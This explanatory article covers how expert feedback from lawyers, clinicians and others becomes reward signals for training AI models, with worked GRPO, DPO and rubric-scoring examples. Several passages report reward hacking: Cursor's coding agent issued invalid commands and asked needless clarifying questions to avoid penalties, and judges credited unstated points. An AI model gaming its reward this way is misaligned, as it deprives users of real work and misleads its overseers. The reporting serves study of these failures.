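# Expert feedback as a training signal for professional AI tasks, and whether it can be replicated

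## What expert feedback is and how a model learns from it

Expert feedback is an assessment of an AI model's work by people qualified in the relevant field. AI companies collect it from lawyers, accountants, investors and doctors, turn it into scores, and use the scores to train and test models. An expert can label an answer ("safe to send to the client"), choose between two answers, correct the text, or list the criteria that a good answer should meet.

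Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a memo on a supply contract that her client wants to end because deliveries keep arriving late. The contract allows termination for a "material breach", and only after the supplier has had thirty days' written notice to fix the problem. The model writes four versions. The first is fluent and confident, but it advises the client to terminate tomorrow and misses the notice period altogether. The second finds the notice period but assumes that late delivery is a material breach. The third argues carefully about whether the breach is material but miscounts the notice period. The fourth is wordy, but it gets both points right and names the facts that would change the advice. Someone then has to judge which memo is good and explain why. A competent contracts lawyer might score them 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 out of 1, and a model can learn something from those scores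 alone.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a language model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B straight after pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a version of Llama with further training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

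Post-training, or fine-tuning, is all training after pretraining. The base model is the model before a given round of post-training. Post-training usually starts with imitation, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them token by token. A law firm could do this with its best memos. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that imitation doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. This is a serious defect when training a model to write legal memos. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also easier than writing a good one, so a lawyer can produce more judgements than memos in an hour.

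Reinforcement learning uses those judgements. The model produces a whole answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Getting the rewards is difficult because a training run needs so many of them. In one run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model answer 32 questions sixteen times each at every step for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. A lawyer who spent ten minutes marking each memo would need more than 400 years of full-time work to mark that many.

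Developers therefore use software to extend the expert's judgement, commonly in one of two ways. One is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict the score people would give. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, people pick the better of two texts, and the reward model gives each text a score. The gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring text. That chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people actually made. It does this by minimising −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred text, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a gap into a probability.

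The other way is to use a judge, a general language model that checks an answer against each item in a rubric (a written list of criteria). Much of the expert's knowledge is then in sentences that another expert can read and dispute, whereas a reward model stores it in parameters that are hard to interpret.

This kind of training doesn't require owning one of the strongest models, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, and train it further. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and a single machine with eight graphics processors. But training on that scale can add only so much. Lambert argues that light post-training mostly draws out ability the base model already has. A lawyer's scores could plausibly get a model to check the notice period every time, but they are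 unlikely to teach it contract law from nothing.

### One training step in numbers

DeepSeek and Gunjal's team both trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. The older standard method needs an extra model, typically a copy of the one in training, to estimate what score to expect for an answer. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

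The lawyer's four scores have a mean of 0.5. Their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. That average is (0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04) ÷ 4 = 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. Each memo's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

| Memo | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | What training does |
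|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, misses the notice period | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.41 | makes it less likely |
| 2, assumes the breach is material | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 3, miscounts the notice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 4, gets both points right | 0.7 | +0.2 | +1.41 | makes it more likely |

Dividing by the number of answers follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one fewer would give ±1.22, but the direction would be the same.

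The update then adjusts the parameters so that every token of the fourth memo becomes slightly more probable as a response to that request, and every token of the first slightly less. All the tokens in a memo have the same advantage, so the padding in the fourth memo is reinforced as much as its analysis, and any sound paragraph in the first becomes less probable along with the rest. Over thousands of questions these errors should mostly cancel out, but if padding tends to go with high scores, the model learns to pad. To keep each step small, the formula stops crediting a change once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion of its old value, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

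Only the differences between scores within the group count. If the lawyer had marked every memo 0.2 lower, the advantages would be identical, and the model would still move towards the best memo, even if all four were poor. The advantages would also be identical if she had given 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small gaps up to the size of large ones. A difference of 0.02 might disappear if she scored the memos again, but training would still act on it at full strength. Lambert describes a proposal to leave out the division, which would make the advantages from these closer scores a tenth the size of those from her original scores. It would also weaken the signal from very hard questions, where one answer out of many succeeds and the model has the most to gain from it. If all four memos get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns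 nothing from the lawyer's work on that question.

### What a program can check

For some tasks, a program can mark the model's work, so no person has to. If the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the model's final answer and compare it with 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the function and check that the tenth is 55. DeepSeek used checks like these to reward its model, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

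A legal memo on whether late delivery amounts to a material breach has no known correct answer to check it against, because the question depends on how a court would weigh the delays against the purpose of the contract, and most such disputes never reach a court. Accounting estimates are similar. A company has to state how much of the money its customers owe will probably never be paid. If it sets aside 4% and loses 6%, the estimate may still have been reasonable on the evidence available that day, so even the eventual outcome doesn't settle whether the accountant did good work. A program can check parts of the work, such as whether a cited case exists or a column adds up, but not the judgement that the client is paying for.

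Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this the "verification gap" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics. The training method carries over because, as Gunjal and colleagues observe, a program check amounts to a rubric with a single criterion, but the reward is harder to trust. DeepSeek refused to use reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where the reward goes up but the work gets no better. It had no alternative for general questions, but used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage because it had found that longer use could bring the problem back. A model has few ways to trick a check that compares its number with 77, but it has many more ways to raise a score that stands in for a lawyer's opinion without improving the work, and it is likely to find some of them over several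 million attempts.

### From paid annotators to professionals

Early work on learning from human judgement did not need experts. In 2017 researchers trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019, on several tasks that included summarisation. Its 2020 project focused on summaries, used larger models and collected data much more carefully. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the paper on that project, reports that annotators in the 2019 work often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, which made the trained models worse. For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors instead of using crowdsourcing sites, paid them by the hour, and trained them through a shared chat room and video calls. The resulting dataset contained 64,832 comparisons between summaries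 of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this feedback beat one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Those contractors did the job well, agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This doesn't show that trained, well-paid generalists could also mark legal memos. Stiennon and colleagues had limited the posts to topics that the general population can understand, and an annotator with the whole post on the screen can see whether a summary is faithful to it. Whether a contract memo is right depends largely on the law of the jurisdiction and how courts there have read the word "material", neither of which is on the screen. A careful annotator without legal training would see four well-written memos and might well prefer the first, which could get the client sued.

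The model would then learn that preference. OpenAI's annotators tended to like longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest length allowed. With length held constant, the preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain was real. With memos, much less of the gain could be real, because a lay reader can see length and confidence but can't spot a misread clause. Annotators could look up the law, but when OpenAI considered questions that take a lot of research to verify, it concluded that gathering enough evaluations would take a long time. Specialists would need less time because they have already done most of the research.

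AI companies turned to professionals in stages. OpenAI applied the 2020 recipe to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and to ChatGPT at the end of that year. Lambert writes that within a year or two, models answered ordinary requests better than most human writers could at scale, and demand for human work shifted towards problems at the edge of what models can do. From late 2024 the industry put much of its effort into rewards that a program can check, which left an obvious gap in professional work. In 2025 Gunjal's team tested its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. By 2025–26 AI companies were hiring lawyers, accountants and other credentialed professionals, often through firms that specialise in supplying them.

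### Two meanings of "replicate"

Whether this feedback can be replicated depends on what "replicate" means. In one sense, a machine replicates the expert's judgement if it ranks the four memos as the lawyer would, for the reasons she would give. Machine judgements are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. DeepSeek already uses machine judgements for general questions. To train its reward model for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas machine feedback is consistent but biased. Averaging over more human judgements reduces the noise, but asking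 the same machine again doesn't correct an error it makes every time. If no machine can tell that late delivery may fall short of a material breach, even a million machine comparisons will teach the model the same mistake.

In the other sense, a rival company replicates the signal by obtaining feedback that trains a model equally well. It could hire its own lawyers, or learn from the first company's published criteria or from its model's answers. This is the sense that matters to an investor who wants to know whether a collection of expert judgements protects a business, and Lambert reports that many in the industry regard human data as a substantial moat.

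Whether a machine can replace the expert and whether a rival can replicate the feedback are questions that can have different answers. A rival with enough money can recruit equally good contracts lawyers even if no machine ever learns to grade a memo. If an off-the-shelf model can grade it, the rival can presumably buy the same model, and the first company's archive of lawyers' scores loses much of its value. But if a model can grade the memo only because its owner tuned it on years of private corrections, the machine has replaced the expert, yet the rival still has to find its own experts.

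## Choosing what to ask of the experts

The contracts lawyer scored the four memos, but a project could have asked her for another form of feedback. These forms take very different amounts of her time and provide different information, and each can teach the model something she never intended.

### Labels

The simplest request is for a label. The expert reads an item and puts it in one of a few categories, such as "relevant to the client's question" or "not relevant". Labeling takes little longer than reading the item. Harvey's *Scaling AI Evaluation Through Expertise* (2025) describes how the company, which sells AI tools to law firms, uses such labels to test its search system. Experts working with Harvey write legal questions and pick out the documents that best support an answer to each. Harvey's engineers then measure how many of those documents the system finds, and how much of what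 it finds is relevant.

Training on labels can use an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the model's label equals the expert's and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model labels one document sixteen times and matches the lawyer's label twelve times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so under GRPO each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1.73. The reward is computed directly from the expert's label, without a reward model or judge, so the model can't raise its score by writing persuasively.

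A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and less when one answer is much more common. If 95 of every 100 documents are irrelevant, the average label carries 0.29 bits, and a model that always answers "irrelevant" gets an average reward of 0.95. Training on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents fixes that, but it is harder to make up for the label's lack of a reason. A model that calls a contract relevant because it contains the client's name gets the same reward as one that found the termination clause. Labels therefore suit tasks whose output is a decision, such as sorting documents, much better than they suit writing memos.

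### Comparing two answers

When an expert picks the better of two answers, the reward models described earlier learn from her choice through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If r_A is higher by 1.1, the chance that the expert prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), or 75%. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, the expert should prefer A to C 90% of the time. The formula assumes that a single number can represent an answer's quality. If lawyers prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its caution, no set of scores fits their choices.

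Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same choices without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's reward to be β log(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy, and β is a constant. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

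The request is x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected one y_l. When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the bracket must reach 11 to give a reward gap of 1.1. The preferred memo must then have become about 60,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one, or roughly 1% per token in a memo of 1,000 tokens. Because the loss depends only on the gap, a run can also lower it by making both memos less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

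*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons against rubric scoring with 51 practising lawyers. The team took 30 tasks from Harvey's private test set and prompted a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. On any one task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or chose between them in pairs. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The pooled comparisons nearly reproduced the intended order of quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For rubric scores, the average was 0.15. On individual rubric criteria, answers of different quality tied about three-quarters of the time, so these particular rubrics did little to separate them.

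Pooling makes comparisons look more reliable than they are individually, though. A single comparison favoured the better answer only 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores. About seventeen lawyers judged each pair of quality levels, and if each is independently right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. A project that pays one lawyer per pair gets only the 67% accuracy. Pooling also doesn't correct for a preference that the lawyers share.

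### Length, tone and style

The lawyers in this study may have shared a preference for longer answers. The excellent answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so Yang's team retested 300 of the original comparisons. They kept the excellent answer unchanged and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The share of choices favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

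A simple model separates the effects of quality (Q) and length (L), both in percentage points. Before the change, 50 + Q + L = 70.3, and afterwards 50 + Q − L = 43.7. That makes L 13.3 and Q 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. With length balanced, lawyers would have picked the better answer about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, because only twelve lawyers took part and the longer rewrites may have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked. But half the original pairs differed by about 600 words or more, which is more than most people read in two minutes. Even though each answer appeared in two pairs, many of these judgements probably came from skimming, which may account for some of the time that comparisons save.

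Clinicians also tended to prefer longer answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Wu's team then added style to the Bradley–Terry formula, roughly as σ(r_A − r_B + γd), where d is the difference in features such as length and γ is a weight estimated from the data. Bold text and lists had a significant effect, but length did not, and the ranking of the twelve models barely changed. The stable ranking is reassuring for a hospital choosing a model, but less so for training, which compares answers from the same model. There, adding a list may be an easier way to win than improving the diagnosis.

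Clinicians can also prefer a model that is less safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' preferences, drawn from 26,804 comparisons, with ratings from −2 to +2, where a negative rating means a clinically meaningful failure. The most preferred model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B failed in 6.8% and came second from last in preference. The models were not all tested on the same cases, which could explain part of this mismatch. "Surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did, but the study counted completeness as a surface feature, and a complete answer can be safer.

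Tone also has a small effect on preferences, though the evidence comes from general data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were slightly more often joyful or loving, and rejected ones slightly more often angry. Harvey (2025) reported on 13 May that tone, style and structure were driving lawyers' preferences in a growing number of cases, as models converged on the right answer. Harvey gave no figures, but the reasoning is sound. If both memos get the notice period right, the lawyer has to choose on something else, such as tone or structure, and a model trained on her choice learns that preference. A model therefore learns less about correctness from comparisons as it improves, unless the project keeps finding requests that it still gets wrong.

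Some apparent differences in style are differences in substance. ZenML's *Building and Evaluating Legal AI at Scale with Domain Expert Integration* (2025), a summary of a Harvey presentation, describes two factually correct answers about a contract clause that in-house lawyers rated very differently. The preferred answer had more nuance and more detail on definitions, which a lawyer may well need. Penalising length would also lower that answer's score.

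A better remedy is to tell the experts what to judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many projects don't specify the grounds for a preference, especially when the annotators are experts, and that even experts fall back on shortcuts when they assess citations. A project can also match the lengths of the two answers, or ask for a separate accuracy score and act when it conflicts with the expert's preference. Elhassan's team took the second approach and built an adjusted ranking by reversing a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness.

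### Scores on a scale

Scores can show that two answers are both poor, which a comparison can't. Harvey's experts rate answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which model wrote them. When Harvey replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in a system for complex legal questions, the mean score rose from 5.10 to 5.63. Scoring an answer should also take less time than comparing two, if the expert reads with equal care, because she reads only one.

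To turn the score into a reward, a developer can rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which puts those two means at 0.68 and 0.77. But experts may use the scale differently. If one lawyer's 5 means the same as another's 6, a reward model trained on both partly learns who did the marking. The difference cancels out when one lawyer marks every answer in a GRPO group, because only gaps within the group count. Otherwise, developers can subtract each lawyer's average score or turn the scores into pairs. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) used pairs for questions on European financial regulation, with three language models as judges. It selected pairs where all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one scored the two answers 1.5 points or more apart on a five-point scale. The rule would work equally well with human judges, but it discards close calls, where expert judgment is arguably most valuable.

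An average over several qualities can also hide a serious failure in one of them. *FinRegQA-EU* averages accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for the other three gets the same 4.0 as an answer that scores 4 for all four, although clients would not consider the two equally good.

### Corrections

Professionals correct drafts all the time, so their corrections can cost almost nothing to collect as feedback. Suppose a client gave written notice on 1 March, and the model's draft advises that she may terminate the contract on 15 March. The lawyer changes "on 15 March" to "from 31 March, if the supplier has not fixed the problem". The request and the two versions make a preference pair for DPO, with the edited version as the preferred response (y_w) and the draft as the rejected one (y_l). The two texts differ only where the lawyer changed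 something, so length and tone can explain little of the preference.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe two other uses for the same correction. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, or train it to reduce the amount of editing needed. Imitation works best when the user fixes everything. If she fixes only the worst faults, the edited version is a poor example to copy, but it is still better than the draft, so the two remain a valid preference pair. In an experiment with simulated users, imitation cut the editing that summaries needed (edit distance relative to the summary's length) from 0.95 to 0.54 when the training edits were thorough, but only to 0.93 when they were partial. Adding the DPO loss to the imitation loss cut it to 0.21 and 0.36 respectively, although DPO alone did better on emails.

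An editor often knows things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 clinical encounters in which software drafted a note and a clinician revised it. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's input didn't support, such as a recent test result. Training a model to reproduce such additions teaches it to make up details. To test this, Jeong's team simulated edits to hospital summaries, adding details from real clinicians' notes. Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's records. For one model, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain in similarity and largely avoided the loss of faithfulness.

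The team also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's habits, but its software agreed with experts on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases. The experts took an average of 18 minutes to judge a single edit, so cleaning corrections can take a lot of expert time even when collecting them takes no extra effort.

Experts can also mark what is wrong and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons. Doing this for two answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds, against 419 for the choice alone. The model then rewrote the disliked passages. With 277 pairs in each case, training on pairs of original and fully rewritten answers gave an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head contests)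 of 1612, against 1465 for training on the plain choices. This is a strong result for marking passages, since it took annotators little extra time, but the material was restaurant reviews, news and similar documents, and the model was small. Near-identical pairs are also risky, as training sometimes collapsed when the team applied standard DPO to chains of small edits.

### Demonstrations and written criteria

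A demonstration, which is a complete answer written by the expert, carries far more information than a choice between two answers, and it can show the model something that none of its own attempts contain. Training the model to imitate it, by minimising −log π(y|x), brings back the problem of hidden knowledge. When Jeong's team trained on the clinicians' original notes instead of edited drafts, faithfulness fell in much the same way.

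Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared demonstrations with preferences at fixed budgets, on summaries, general helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend more on preferences, but not the whole budget. In mathematics, starting with demonstrations greatly improved results, even when they took only a tenth of the budget, because the untrained model rarely showed its working and training on preferences alone didn't change that.

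Their main comparison treats the two kinds of example as equally expensive, though they also tried cost ratios of up to ten to one. In professional work, the ratio can be much higher. Yang and colleagues valued freelance lawyers' time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a two-minute comparison costs about $4 and a two-hour memo costs $250, a ratio of about sixty to one. With a gap that large, it seems sensible to collect a few dozen demonstrations to establish the form of the work, then use cheaper feedback.

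Instead of comparing answers, experts can write down what a good answer must contain and let a judge do the marking. A lawyer writes "states the thirty-day notice period" once, and the judge can check for it in every answer the model produces during training. Comparisons can be reused this way only if a reward model generalises from them. However, the model gets no reward for including anything the lawyer forgot to write down.

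### Traces of use

Software companies can also watch what users do instead of asking them for feedback. The code editor Cursor suggests changes as a programmer types, and its model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A legal drafting tool could raise the threshold to 80% by using rewards of 0.2 for acceptance and −0.8 for rejection.

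Such signals take no expert time, but they measure what people did, which is not always what they thought of the work. A lawyer may accept a clause because she is in a hurry, or discard a good memo because the client settled. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users of a conversational model tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it at the end of a chat, amid thanks and goodbyes. A reward built on those reactions favoured long answers and risked encouraging flattery, so the developers used it only to help rank candidate answers. Meta also encountered reward hacking when it trained on "Love" reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

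*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's coding agent learned to exploit its reward. Cursor retrains the agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed a steep fall in the rate of editing and changed the reward. Each retraining uses billions of tokens of user interactions, so a shift like that can show up quickly. A law firm has far less data, and ZenML notes that confidentiality can keep even bug reports from the software's maker.

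### Matching the request to the task

At the pace in Yang's study, a lawyer can complete about 31 comparisons or 13 rubric scores in an hour. It is still unknown which would train the better model, because Yang and colleagues tested them only as ways of measuring quality. The pairings below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Task | What to ask for | Main thing to guard against |
|---|---|---|
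| Sorting documents, flagging clauses or transactions | Labels | One category swamping the rest; right answers for wrong reasons |
| Memos that differ mainly in judgement or persuasiveness | Blind comparisons at matched length, with a separate accuracy score | Skimming, and a taste for length or tone |
| Deciding whether a system is good enough to release | Scores on a scale | Lenient and harsh markers; averages that hide a serious error |
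| Drafts that professionals revise anyway, such as clinical notes | Corrections, or marked passages if time is short | Facts the model never had; personal habits |
| A format or procedure the model doesn't yet follow | A few dozen demonstrations, then cheaper feedback | Cost; facts the model never had |
| Work with points that every good answer must cover, such as a tax memo | Written criteria | Qualities that nobody wrote down |
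| Small, frequent suggestions inside a product | Traces of use | Hurried acceptance, and a model that learns to avoid the penalty |

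## Writing criteria and turning them into a score

A judge that marks memos against a lawyer's written criteria can apply only what she wrote. If a criterion is vague, or the formula that combines the criteria gives a small fault too much weight, training can reward the worse memo.

### How experts write a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI, a training-data supplier, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance, and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience.

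Each expert began with a question that she or her clients would really ask. Scale encouraged her to hint at the jurisdiction, which leaves less room for argument about the right answer. She then wrote 10 to 30 criteria. For each one, she chose a level of importance and then a weight within that level's range. Scale used this order to make the weights more consistent.

| Level | Weight | What belongs there |
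|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Points without which the answer fails |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Points that clearly improve an answer but that it could do without |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Optional extras |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Irrelevant tangents and other minor issues |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Misleading reasoning or wrong facts in an answer that is still broadly valid |
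| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Errors that make the whole answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Scale also had rules for writing the criteria. Each criterion must be atomic (it checks one thing) and objective, so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. It must also be self-contained. In a task about a man who filmed the police in New Hampshire, a criterion should be "cites Glik v. Cunniffe" rather than "cites the leading case", because the judge may not know which case that is. The criteria must not overlap, or a model would lose points twice for one mistake, and together they should cover everything in a perfect answer.

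A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked the wording against the rules. Finally, experts who had not written the task reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. Some criteria still overlap. In the New Hampshire rubric, several critically important criteria reward much the same point, that an officer working in public view has no reasonable expectation of privacy. An answer that misses this point loses the marks for all of them.

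It is less clear how much the weights matter. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on several versions of the same machine-written medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, 37.2% without the criteria about faults, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. This suggests that experts with time to improve a rubric would do better to add a missing criterion than to choose between a weight of 6 and a weight of 7. The result for faults may not carry over to human rubrics, because a lawyer who has corrected hundreds of drafts can identify likely mistakes more reliably than a model can. Gunjal and colleagues also found that using one generic list for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", worked less well than using rubrics written for each question.

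### A rubric for the contract memo

For the memo on late deliveries, a first attempt at a criterion might read: "Correctly explains the notice requirement and adequately analyses the breach." This criterion breaks three of Scale's rules. It checks two things, so a judge has to guess what to do with the second memo, which identifies the notice period but assumes the breach is material. "Correctly" isn't self-contained, because the judge would have to know what the contract requires. And two careful readers could easily disagree about "adequately".

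The fix is to split the criterion into parts and write the right answer into each, as in the first three rows below. The third memo miscounts the notice period, and the table assumes it gives sixty days.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 | Memo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the client must give written notice before terminating | +10 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| States that the supplier has thirty days from the notice to fix the problem | +8 | no | yes | no | yes |
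| States that the late deliveries may not amount to a material breach | +8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Names at least one fact that would change the advice, such as the losses the delays caused | +6 | no | no | no | yes |
| Advises the client to terminate before the thirty days are over | −10 | yes | no | no | no |
| Runs to more than 800 words | −2 | no | no | no | yes |

The fifth criterion nearly overlaps with the first, since a memo that omits the notice clause will often recommend terminating too soon. It is worth keeping, though, because a memo can describe the clause correctly and still recommend terminating too soon.

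The verb "states" also matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit for a criterion and three stronger models all withheld it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. The wording "discusses whether the breach is material" would invite the last error, because a memo that declares the breach material in one sentence has mentioned the topic. Better wording can't prevent all such errors, but it takes the lawyer very little effort.

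### Two ways to add up the points

Suppose a different rubric has three desired points, worth 10, 6 and 4, and one fault, worth −8. An answer contains the first and third points and also the fault. Two common formulas give it different scores.

Subtracting faults: (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 6/20 = 0.30

Crediting avoided faults: (10 + 4 + 0) / (10 + 6 + 4 + 8) = 14/28 = 0.50

Akyürek and colleagues use subtraction for their main results, following HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues use the crediting formula as a training reward. This formula adds 8 points to the numerator when an answer avoids the fault, and its denominator is the sum of all the weights' absolute values. A blank answer therefore scores 0 under subtraction but 8/28, or 0.29, under crediting. An answer that only commits the fault scores −0.40 under subtraction and 0 under crediting.

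The score under subtraction also depends on how the expert words a fault. If the expert rewrites the fault as a desired point ("avoids this error", worth +8), the same answer gets 14/28 = 0.50 instead of 0.30. Under crediting, it gets 0.50 with either wording. Akyürek's team uses an equivalent of the crediting formula to compare categories of criteria, partly because on some tasks a category contains only faults, so subtraction would divide by zero.

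The choice of formula can change which model ranks first. Suppose models X and Y are scored on the task above and on a second task with 20 points available and no faults listed. Under subtraction, X scores 0.30 on the first task, as before, and 0.75 on the second. Y earns the same points as X on the first task but avoids the fault, so it scores 0.70, and it scores 0.40 on the second. Y has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.525. Under crediting, X's score on the first task becomes 0.50 and Y's becomes 0.79. Scores on the second task stay the same because it lists no faults, and X now has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.59. Anyone comparing published rubric scores needs to know which formula produced them.

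In training, the choice matters much less. If P is the total weight of the desired points on a task and N is the total weight of the faults, then

crediting score = (P × subtraction score + N) / (P + N)

GRPO compares answers to the same task, so P and N are fixed. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant N/(P + N), and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor P/(P + N), so crediting and subtraction give identical advantages. The advantages differ only if the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In this example, crediting would then shrink them to 20/28, or 71%, of their size under subtraction, and tasks with long lists of faults would have less influence on the model.

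The weights themselves do affect training. By subtraction, the four contract memos score −0.31, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.94, which matches the lawyer's ordering. Their advantages are −1.63, +0.27, +0.27 and +1.09. When she scored the memos directly, the two middle ones had advantages of zero. Now training makes both slightly more likely, although one assumes the breach is material and the other gets the notice period wrong. The −10 for the first memo is partly responsible. A severe penalty discourages the worst answers, but it also lowers the group's mean, which raises the advantages of mediocre answers. Without that criterion, the middle memos would have advantages of +0.14.

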